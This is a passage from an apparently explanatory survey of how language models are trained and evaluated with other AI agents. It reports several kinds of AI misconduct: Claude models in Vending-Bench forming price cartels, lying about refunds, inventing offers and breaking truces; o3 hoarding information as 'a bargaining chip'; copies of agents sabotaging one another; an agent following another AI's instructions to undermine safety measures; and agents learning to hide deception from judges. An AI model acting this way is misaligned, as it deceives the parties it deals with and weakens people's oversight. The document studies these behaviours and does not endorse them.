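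### An orchestrator and its frozen subagents

Moonshot AI avoided much of this problem by training only one side. Its Kimi K2.5 model can act as an orchestrator that creates subagents, gives each a piece of the work and combines their results. According to Moonshot's own report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents are frozen copies from fixed intermediate stages of training, and only the orchestrator learns. Moonshot's stated reasons are that joint training is unstable and that the final answer, right or wrong, does not show whether each subagent did its job.

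The survey describes a later stage in which both sides train together, but Moonshot's report says the design deliberately avoids joint training. Moonshot instead describes changing the partner from small subagents to larger ones.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. On its own it may never teach delegation, because an orchestrator that always does everything itself produces no rollouts in which delegating could prove better. So $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. The orchestrator could exploit this by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ counters that by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so only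 the final result counts by the end.

Training also limits the number of *critical steps*, which measures how long the job takes when subagents work at the same time:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

$S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step dividing 18 steps of work among three subagents. A split of 14, 2 and 2 counts as 15 critical steps, while an even split counts as 7. The prompts contain no instruction to delegate, but many of the tasks are too large for one agent to finish within the limit.

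On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the team scored 78.4% and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. However, a single agent that discarded its context when it ran out of room reached 74.9%, so much of the gain may come from having more room to work. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching a given score on WideSearch, another search benchmark, 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. These results do not compare a trained orchestrator with an untrained one, so they do not isolate what the training taught. According to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, the next version uses the same training method and can run up to 300 subagents.

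Moonshot's training program treats the subagents' outputs as observations from the environment, as it would a search engine's results. But a frozen model can still be more than a tool, since a frozen simulated user can meet all four conditions. A subagent starts with its own empty memory and has only the information the orchestrator gives it. The orchestrator therefore has to account for what the subagent lacks and write a brief that it will not misread, which is unnecessary with a database. The subagent also returns a selective account of its work, which may contain plausible mistakes.

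A subagent is like a tool in that its only goal is to complete its assignment. The orchestrator can learn to brief the subagent and check its work, but it has no need to work out a motive behind what the subagent says. How much it learns about checking depends on how often subagents are wrong and whether their errors affect the score. Yang and colleagues often saw subagents' false claims reach the final answer, so working with subagents clearly requires this skill.

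The subagents receive instructions from another AI system and report back to it, but they learn nothing from this because their weights never change in response.

### A chess engine as a partner

A second model is harder to classify as a partner or a tool when it is a skilled agent that cannot talk. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a frozen chess engine, Lc0. The tasks included predicting the moves of human players of different strengths, rating how interesting a puzzle is, and commenting on games. Lc0 cannot write commentary, and the language model cannot analyze the position well enough on its own.

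The language model decided when to consult the engine and which position to ask about, including positions that had not occurred. In one version, the engine replied with a short text listing its preferred moves with their probabilities and evaluations. In the other, the language model also received 32 vectors, which a small connecting network trained together with it computed from the engine's internal activity. The loss mask excluded the vectors, and the reward depended on the task.

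The text-only model came to follow the engine's recommendation regardless of the task. This works poorly for predicting a weak player's moves, because weak players often miss the best move. The model with the vectors learned to query hypothetical positions and look several moves ahead.

Formally, this training meets all four conditions. The model reads the reply before acting again, the reply depends on the position the model chose, good use of the reply raises the reward, and the engine has information that the model lacks. The engine is also designed to win, which is different from the aim of the task, and learning to discount advice from a source with a different aim is useful with any agent. But the engine responds only to the position, not to why the model asked, and it cannot misunderstand, object or change its approach. So Harini and colleagues' model practised consulting an expert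 tool more than dealing with another party.

The text-only result also shows that meeting the test's conditions gives the policy a chance to learn but doesn't guarantee that it will. The text-only model had the same opportunities to query the engine and the same rewards, yet it learned only to comply. A policy may not learn if the messages carry too little of the information it needs.

| Training | Who learns | Reads the other's output before acting again | Output depends on what the learner did | Using it well changes the reward | Other side has information or aims of its own |
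|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma and Split No-Comm | Both players | Yes, but only moves | Yes | Yes | Partly conflicting aims |
| Trust-and-Split | Both players | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| One report from tester to coder | Both agents | Only the coder | Only what the coder reads, if it wrote the original program | Yes, for the coder | Information |
| Discussion in MAPoRL | All the models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Information |
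| Kimi's parallel agents | Orchestrator only | Yes | Yes, through the brief | Yes | Information |
| Chess engine | Language model only | Yes | Yes, through the position | Yes | Information and a fixed aim |

### Conventions that fail with strangers

Partners that train together can succeed by developing habits that only they share. In the two-answer example, a truthful speaker and a listener who follows its replies score 1. A speaker who always gives the wrong answer and a listener who always chooses the other answer also score 1, so the reward is the same for both conventions. If the two pairs swap partners, everyone scores 0.

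Language models are unlikely to reverse the meaning of "yes", since they begin with ordinary English and most training methods penalise drifting far from the starting model. Smaller conventions are more plausible. Suppose a coding subagent learns to write "done" only after it has run the tests. An orchestrator that trains with it can safely learn to skip its own check. If the orchestrator is then paired with a new subagent that writes "done" as soon as the code exists, it will accept untested work. This matters in practice when agents from different developers have to cooperate. Kimi K2.6 came with a research preview of such coordination, according to the May 2026 survey.

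The direct test is to train several teams separately, swap their members and see how much performance falls. Piche and colleagues' results contain a limited version of it. In Trust-and-Split, two copies of a model trained with Advantage Alignment earned a combined 83.2 a round. When such a model played with a separately trained cooperator, the pair earned 82.0. The models evidently understood each other without having trained together, but both had started from the same Qwen model, and the game requires little more than naming one's hand. Pairs of cooperators had earned 99.8 together, so the cooperators did lose something by changing partners. We can't tell from these figures how much of that loss came from misunderstanding and how much from the other side taking advantage.

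By contrast, Suh and colleagues' assistant improved with its role-player but not measurably with people. The role-player was frozen, so the two had not developed a convention together, but the assistant had still adapted to that one partner in a way that did not carry over to people.

A store of earlier copies is only a partial remedy. The copies all come from one model and may share its conventions, so practice with them does more to prevent forgetting than to prepare the policy for unfamiliar partners. Moonshot's change from small to larger subagents also adds some variety, but training with models from several developers would prepare the policy better for unfamiliar partners.

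Efficiency also encourages private codes. Harini and colleagues' vectors are close to an extreme example, because the connecting network and the language model learned together how to convey one engine's internal activity. This channel earned higher rewards than text on every task, and the gap widened during training. The gap persisted when the researchers enlarged the language model from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model could not read the vectors without training of its own, so the system has to use ordinary language with a model that hasn't had that training.

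## What laboratories disclose about training with other agents

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and their methods are public. Developers reveal far less about how they train their strongest models. Statements from 2026 show that OpenAI trains such models with other agents in a minority of cases, and that Anthropic trained one model to withstand hostile agents and then dropped that training.

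### OpenAI's isolated and multi-agent samples

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the clearest statement. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. In "some fraction of samples", it turns on features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can communicate with one another. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI adds that it trains its frontier models to communicate through a specific collaboration tool, which lets a model start a small number of subagents, assign them tasks and exchange information with them.

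Such samples can meet all four conditions. An agent can read its teammates' messages before it acts again, those messages depend on the brief it wrote, and they contain results of work it has not done. If the reward depends on the final result, using the messages well also increases the reward. But OpenAI's description omits how large the fraction is, how the agents share the reward, and whether the subagents learn too or stay frozen, as they did when Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator. The agents also work on the same task, so they practice with partners who share their interests and who may be wrong but have little reason to mislead them.

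A small fraction of rollouts can still matter. If 2% of a million rollouts included other agents, the model would practise with them 20,000 times. Some evidence suggests that this practice also affects behaviour elsewhere. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports OpenAI's view that subagent training made its agents more ready to defer to other agents. OpenAI's technical report makes a slightly different claim, that agents trained to collaborate with the tool began to do so where it was not allowed.

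OpenAI bases its explanation on a review of agents' written reasoning during training, not on a comparison with a model trained without the tool. The explanation is plausible because the tool taught agents that collaboration is rewarded. But ordinary training on hard tasks could also reward an agent for getting help wherever it can. Anderson considers this possibility more worrying. A developer can change a single training component but would find it much harder to remove a strategy that many different tasks reward.

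Other models can also play a large part in training without exchanging messages with the policy. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reports that Astra is OpenAI's first model trained with significant supervision from other models. Those models may have scored rollouts or watched for misconduct, and Astra would not have needed to read anything they wrote in either case.

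### Products that run teams of agents

The companies say more about using agents together than about training them together. An example in OpenAI's developer documentation lets GPT-6 Astra run up to two subagents at once. OpenAI instructs Astra to give each of two software releases to a separate subagent, wait for both results and combine them without inventing missing details. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review risky actions before they happen. A research preview in Anthropic's Claude Code runs hundreds of subagents on one job and checks their work.

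Product documentation doesn't show how the models learned to work in teams. A model can delegate without special training, because starting a subagent is much like calling a tool and writing a brief is much like writing instructions for a person. But these models might equally have practised with live subagents or imitated transcripts of successful teams, and the documentation would look the same in all three cases. It also doesn't show whether training ever included a subagent that returned a false report.

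Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has the same gap. On BrowseComp, a team of ten copies of the model scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent, and was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. In another arrangement, the subagents saw only what the lead agent told them, not the original task, so a poor brief could have hurt the result. But these tests compare a team with a single agent, so they do not measure the effect of training for teamwork. The card's general description of training covers web data, other datasets, text generated by other models, and post-training towards the values in Anthropic's constitution, and does not mention other agents.

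Anthropic also asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and early measurements had suggested that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it plans to analyse multi-agent settings in future.

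We can infer little from this failure about how Anthropic trained Opus 5. An orchestrator that had trained only with reliable subagents would probably make this mistake, as the two-answer example shows, but a model that had never trained with subagents might make it too. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in many models.

### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic has disclosed more about one component of an earlier model's training, because it caused problems. The evidence comes mainly from Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which a model starts with \$500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, manages stock and sets prices. Its score is the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and each model's headline score is an average of five runs.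 In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can message each other.

Anthropic writes in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that Opus 4.7 "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". The company found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it fell for scams more easily, negotiated worse deals with other agents, and made less money. "Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

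| Final balance | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort | \$10,937 | \$2,992 | −\$7,945 |
| High effort | \$7,971 | \$5,787 | −\$2,184 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than \$9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

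Earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these practices, Andon Labs found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it. In one run, the model considered whether its agreement with competitors counted as collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

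This is rare public evidence that a frontier developer has trained a model to deal with agents whose aims conflict with its own. Anthropic does not describe the adversaries, so it is unclear how much interaction the training involved. If another model played a dishonest supplier and replied to Opus 4.7, the training could have met all four conditions. If Opus 4.7 only had to recognise prewritten scam messages, nothing it wrote would have changed what came next.

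### Whether the missing training explains the change

According to Anthropic, the training made Opus 4.7 harder to cheat and more willing to cheat others, so removing it reversed both effects. This may well be right, and Anthropic may have better evidence than it has published, since it says it investigates how different training environments affect alignment. But the published results are also consistent with several other explanations.

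The effort setting accounts for much of the difference in money, since the gap at high effort is only 27% of the gap at maximum effort. Moving from high to maximum effort raised Opus 4.7's balance by almost \$3,000 and lowered Opus 4.8's by almost as much. The loss of bargaining skill alone would not explain this, and Andon Labs suggests that the cause was memory. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at high effort, or as Opus 4.7 did at maximum effort. It therefore filled its context more often, and had to replace its record of events with a summary more than twice as often. Anthropic also corrected the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5, to say that the model did best on Vending-Bench at high effort rather than maximum effort.

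Poor memory could also look like gullibility, because a model that forgets which supplier cheated it may pay that supplier again. Poor memory explains the worse prices less convincingly, since a model can usually bargain over a price within a few emails. The prices are therefore better evidence of a lost skill than the final balances are. Other mistakes had little to do with other agents. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

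Chance may also have contributed. If the run with the \$9,000 membership was one of five runs averaged together, that purchase alone could have lowered the average by \$1,800. Anthropic reports no range for the four balances.

The removed component was also not necessarily the only difference between the training of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Even if that component was responsible, either its training in business skills or its training in resisting adversaries could have encouraged dishonesty. A reward for profit might be enough, since the small model that Piche and colleagues trained against gpt-oss-120b learned to lie from such a reward.

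Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of just over \$8,000 in February 2026, and Andon Labs found the same kinds of deception in it as in Opus 4.7. Anthropic cites Opus 4.7 only as one example of a model with the removed training, so Opus 4.6 may have had it too. If it did not, something else was enough to cause the deception.

The misconduct also came back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks after the results for Opus 4.8, calls Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. Opus 5 then set a record with an average balance of \$11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented competing offers when bargaining with suppliers. In the Arena, it broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 abandoned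 an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on new training that would improve business skills without the bad conduct. If Opus 5 received a version of that training, its behaviour fits Anthropic's explanation, and that training still had some of the old fault. If Opus 5 did not receive it, the behaviour must have another source.

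The Arena test encourages misconduct. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview described in *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, the instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 often recognized it was in a simulation and seemed to reject unethical plans to avoid a penalty rather than because they were wrong, so some of its better conduct may reflect caution about the test's rules. But pressure to win does not always lead to misconduct. Over six Arena runs, GPT-5.6 Sol won while paying customers \$655 in refunds, compared with \$8.54 for Opus 5.

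Opus 5's record also suggests that a model can become more honest with users while still bluffing other parties, such as suppliers or competitors. In Anthropic's own audit, Opus 5 deceived users considerably less than Opus 4.8 did. The simulated setting may explain part of this difference, but post-training also gives a model far more practice with users than with peers.

A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model, one with the component and one without, and compare them over many runs at the same effort setting. Until a laboratory publishes such a comparison, the removed training is a likely contributor to Opus 4.7's dishonesty and a likely reason for its better bargaining, but neither causal link is established.

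### Three kinds of joint training and their hazards

Anderson expects laboratories to train agents together more often, and in more complex ways, as they prepare models for larger tasks. He writes that public information shows only the training of subagents. The component removed from Opus 4.8, which he also discusses, suggests that Anthropic had already gone slightly beyond this. He distinguishes three kinds of joint training by how they reward the agents, and predicts different problems for each.

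In *fully cooperative training*, agents succeed or fail together. Anderson's main concern is that they become too willing to drop their own task for one that a group gives them. OpenAI's experience offers some support for this, and there is a small sign of it in Opus 4.8. When the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs tested that model in simulated scenarios, they found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour related to undermining AI safety measures. Anthropic reports that the model was following instructions from another AI system in that case. One case cannot show that training caused the deference, and Anthropic has not confirmed that it trains subagents the way OpenAI does, though Anderson thinks it probably does.

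Cooperative training could also make agents' messages harder for people to read, because limits on tokens and turns reward brevity. This is conjecture for frontier models. Harini and colleagues' chess system shows that a learned channel can work better than text, but its designers built that channel deliberately.

In *relative-performance training*, several agents work on a task and earn rewards according to how much each one contributed. Anderson predicts that they would let others do the work, exaggerate their own part and hide useful results. Suppose an agent has a promising idea. If it keeps the idea to itself, the team has a 50% chance of success and the agent gets 90% of the credit. If it shares the idea, the team's chance rises to 80% but the agent's credit falls to 50%. With a reward of 1 for success, the agent expects

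$$0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45 \quad\text{if it hides the idea}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40 \quad\text{if it shares it}.$$

Training would favour hiding the idea even though sharing it helps the team. The incentive follows from these assumptions, but Anderson cites no frontier model that learned to do this, and presents this kind of training as something laboratories might do. *From Delegation to Coordination* already uses a judge to divide credit by contribution. Whether agents would learn to mislead such a judge depends partly on whether it can tell a real contribution from one that is only claimed.

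*Competitive training* rewards agents for doing better than others, or for making money in a market. Anderson expects it to encourage conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents, and offers Opus 4.7 as evidence. He overstates when he writes that the bad behaviour disappeared once Anthropic removed the training, since Andon Labs still found price-fixing. Piche and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that training against an exploitable partner can teach deception, because they controlled the training, though they used a much smaller model. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, in which Claude agents with conflicting goals sabotaged one another, show that conflict can also arise without a competitive task.

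Anderson's other, more speculative prediction about competition is that learning to resist exploitation may make an agent hold more firmly to its current goal, and so make it harder for people to correct. That would follow if the agent learned to resist every attempt to change its course, but not necessarily if it learned to tell its principal from everyone else.

Adding a judge that penalises deception may not solve these problems. Anderson argues that as long as deception earns more reward than honesty whenever the judge misses it, training may teach agents to hide it better. The experiments on judge hacking make this a serious concern, although a judge that catches most deception could make honesty earn more reward overall.

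OpenAI now plans something similar to what Anthropic removed. After finding that its agents did not choose their collaborators carefully enough, it began building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also wants models to keep to their original task when they meet persuasive peers. Like a defender that trains against attackers, a model in these environments also needs honest partners and a way to check who has the authority to instruct it.

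## Whether practice with people and text carries over to other AI systems

Developers could skip most training with other agents if models learned to deal with each other anyway. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Pre-training text is full of people dealing with each other, so a model that can predict it already knows how people bargain, help and deceive.
2. Another agent's message is text like a user's, so practice with users prepares a model for it.
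3. General ability transfers, so a model that reasons better will also work better with others.
4. Any skill still missing hardly matters, because a model can treat other agents as tools.

The premise about general ability carries the most weight, since a capable enough model could make up for gaps elsewhere.

### What models learn from text about people

Text teaches models some of the skill of coordinating without prior agreement. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models small two-agent games that require this skill. In one, Hint–Guess, a player does well by reading hints as people do, which includes asking why the partner gave this hint and not another. The models matched people's scores and used the same strategies, with no training on the game.

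Software teamwork should be another strong case for carryover, because models have read a great many public discussions between developers. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and could message the other at any time. A script then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. Splitting the work doesn't fully explain the gap, because pairs of human developers in the study solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for the agents.

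Messages made the agents' changes clash less often but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. In 42% of the 50 failed runs the researchers read closely, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the communication broke down. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, had expected closer coordination from models that speak English, but their fluency often hid failures.

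Pre-training may explain this pattern. A network learns to write "I'll add the check at line 100" because people write such sentences, but next-token prediction never tests whether the speaker then adds the check.

Post-training can also change what a model learned from text. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 21 public checkpoints from seven model families at three stages: pre-trained, fine-tuned, and further trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played social dilemmas for 200 rounds, with a history of either the last two rounds or the last forty. On average, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pre-trained models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 after the further training.

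The pre-trained models were not necessarily more cooperative in any useful sense. In one game, a player can pay to give the others a larger benefit. The pre-trained models paid about 54% of the time however large the benefit was, which is close to chance. The later checkpoints paid between 9% and 16% of the time. They may have better understood the incentive not to pay, but they failed to sustain an exchange that would have benefited everyone over 200 rounds. This shift towards selfish play resembles the greedy play that plain training produced in Piche and colleagues' games, although most of the shift had already appeared after fine-tuning on examples.

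### A message from an agent and a message from a user

Messages from people and from other AI systems both reach the model as tokens in its context, and a habit such as asking a clarifying question works the same way whoever replies. But an assistant practises only its own side of the conversation, and nearly always with someone it should serve.

In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), one AI agent, acting for a customer, bought a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies from another AI agent. In 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the product, an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner. A customer's agent, for example, started proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel. This usually happened after seven or more turns. Reasoning models did it in 32.8% of conversations on average and other models in 37.7%, and more reasoning effort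 made no difference. The agents still completed 93% of their transactions, so the problem would not have been visible from the completion rate alone.

Agents playing customers slipped more often than agents playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasise the business's role, which would fit with an assistant practising only one side of the conversation. General ability doesn't explain the differences between models well, because GPT-5 did best among the reasoning models but the small Llama-3.1-8B slipped in only 11.5% of conversations. The experiments had agents on both sides, so they don't show whether the same models would slip with a human seller. The models may have lacked practice as customers rather than practice with AI systems.

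A peer's message also deserves less automatic trust than a user's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, relying entirely on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlap, so the lies eventually contradict what honest scouts report, but nobody warns the model. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. The overlap gave the models a way to tell honest partners from liars, which the policy in the two-answer example lacked, and Mythos 5 used it much better. Because the scouts follow a script, the test covers weighing reports but not questioning a source.

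In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. General suspicion would not have helped, because a group could succeed only if its members volunteered what they alone knew and the others took it seriously. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the right option a majority about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the right option at least three votes in 31% of episodes, so most of the models did about as badly as chance or worse.

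Anthropic's explanation is that most applications test models on fulfilling users' requests, so the models rarely encounter senders who might exploit them. If so, practice with users has prepared these models to understand a message but not to judge how much to trust it.

### Ability alone and ability in pairs

Stronger models tend to work better with others. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of embodied agents, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable.

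Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured how closely the ability to solve a task alone goes with the ability to solve it together. They gave 32 models mazes on a grid of six by six cells. Each of two agents received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. If the shortest path has $a$ steps and the agents' last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, they score

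$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step path scores 0.75. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, given both half-maps.

Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Larger models and reasoning models generally did better in pairs than other models, though Grok 3 did worse than Grok 3 mini. Performance dropped the most for small models distilled from larger ones. In one failed run, a copy of Grok 3 gave each cell's row first and its partner gave the column first. Neither detected the mismatch, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order.

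Results also depended on who spoke first. The table gives average scores for three OpenAI models.

| Model that starts | Second model: o3 | Second model: GPT-4.1 | Second model: GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

When o3 opened, it explained its coordinates, listed every cell on its map and asked for the missing ones. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague proposal to move right, o3 partly copied its style and planned only the next few steps. In another experiment, o3 wrote only the opening message before a second copy of the weak model replaced it. That message alone substantially raised the score, although o3 had seen only half the maze. When o3 instead replaced one of two weak models partway through, it helped less the longer the two had already talked.

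The weak models could evidently follow a shared system of reference once it was in place, but they did not set one up themselves. The strong model did so unprompted, which is evidence for transfer. Davidson and colleagues conclude instead that collaboration is a distinct ability that current training does not develop enough. However, some of the gap between solo and collaborative performance may come from requiring agreement on each move, since a single agent needs no one's consent. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may solve the mazes easily.

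*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) looks at willingness to cooperate as well as skill. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory shows who holds each piece. There is no penalty for asking or sending, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy is therefore to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A program that does this finishes about 204 tasks.

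To find out why models completed fewer tasks than the ideal, the researchers had a program take over either making requests or answering them. When the program makes all the requests, the remaining failures should come from agents that do not share. When it answers all the requests, the remaining failures should come from agents that do not ask or do not finish. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ideal.

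| Model | Ordinary play | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The ranking correlates only weakly (0.16) with the models' general ability, as measured by their Chatbot Arena ratings, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

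The evidence that a model withheld information deliberately is strongest for o3. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about holding information back or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. A small bonus for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the program took over the requests, although removing a source of error should have raised it. But o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests in ordinary play, so the automation may have changed its behaviour, perhaps by sending it too many requests.

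Two other remedies had mixed effects. Spelling out the best policy in three short steps doubled GPT-5 mini's output but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Hiding the other agents' earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's output and cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

The same o3 was one of the best partners in the mazes, where both agents reach the goal or neither does. In Yadav and colleagues' game, each agent had its own tasks and a public board showed what everyone had earned, and o3 apparently acted as if it were in a market. Text about people includes both generous colleagues and hard bargainers. A more capable model can probably imitate either one better, but its capability doesn't determine which one it imitates.

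### Other agents as tools

Much of today's work with several agents requires only a brief and a result, and Anthropic agrees that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tool calls. In its search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, agents working separately needed a similar number of tokens per flaw to agents working as a group, when compared on the directories the separate agents had to search. The group consisted of 45 agents running Mythos Preview, which shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. It found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about half of them outside those directories. The separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

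The approach works less well when agents depend on each other's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. To change the shared code, an agent had to propose the change and get it merged. As the groups grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their proposals, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files.

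Anthropic measured *code sharing* as the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written. Code sharing was low for most models at every group size, and only Sonnet 5 had both relatively high code sharing and a high merge rate. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of good work.

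Unlike a tool, another AI system can have its own instructions, and this difference matters most when they conflict with the model's. In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own.

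Anthropic ran this scenario 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent shut the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. An agent that realises the others have instructions too has a reason to negotiate or ask a person for help, rather than remove what it sees only as a malfunctioning system. In many of the successful runs, agents did ask a person to step in.

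The agents' principals would not always want a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best, and the losers then gave up the work their users had asked for. The agents had learned to settle a dispute between themselves, but nobody had authorised them to do so.

### Two readings of the newer models' results

Newer Claude models generally did better in these experiments. The simplest explanation is that they reason better in general, including about other agents. Anthropic reports that more intelligent models perform better with hidden information.

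But Anthropic does not describe how it trained these models, and they may have practised something similar. It changed such training between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so a newer model can differ from an older one for reasons unrelated to ability. The results are also uneven. Sonnet 5, which ranks below the Mythos models in Anthropic's range, was better than Mythos Preview at working on shared code, and the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before they made peace. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from stronger intelligence or from alignment at the individual level. That conclusion deserves some weight because the company knows how it trained these models, but it has published comparisons of finished models, not of ways of training them.

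Direct evidence that training can add something comes from smaller models. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, had copies of a model choose the best of four options from a table of ratings. Each copy saw only part of the table. Because the task is so simple, a program can calculate the probability $P_i$ that agent $i$ should give to the right option after each message. It adds up how surprising the right answer would be to each member of the team,

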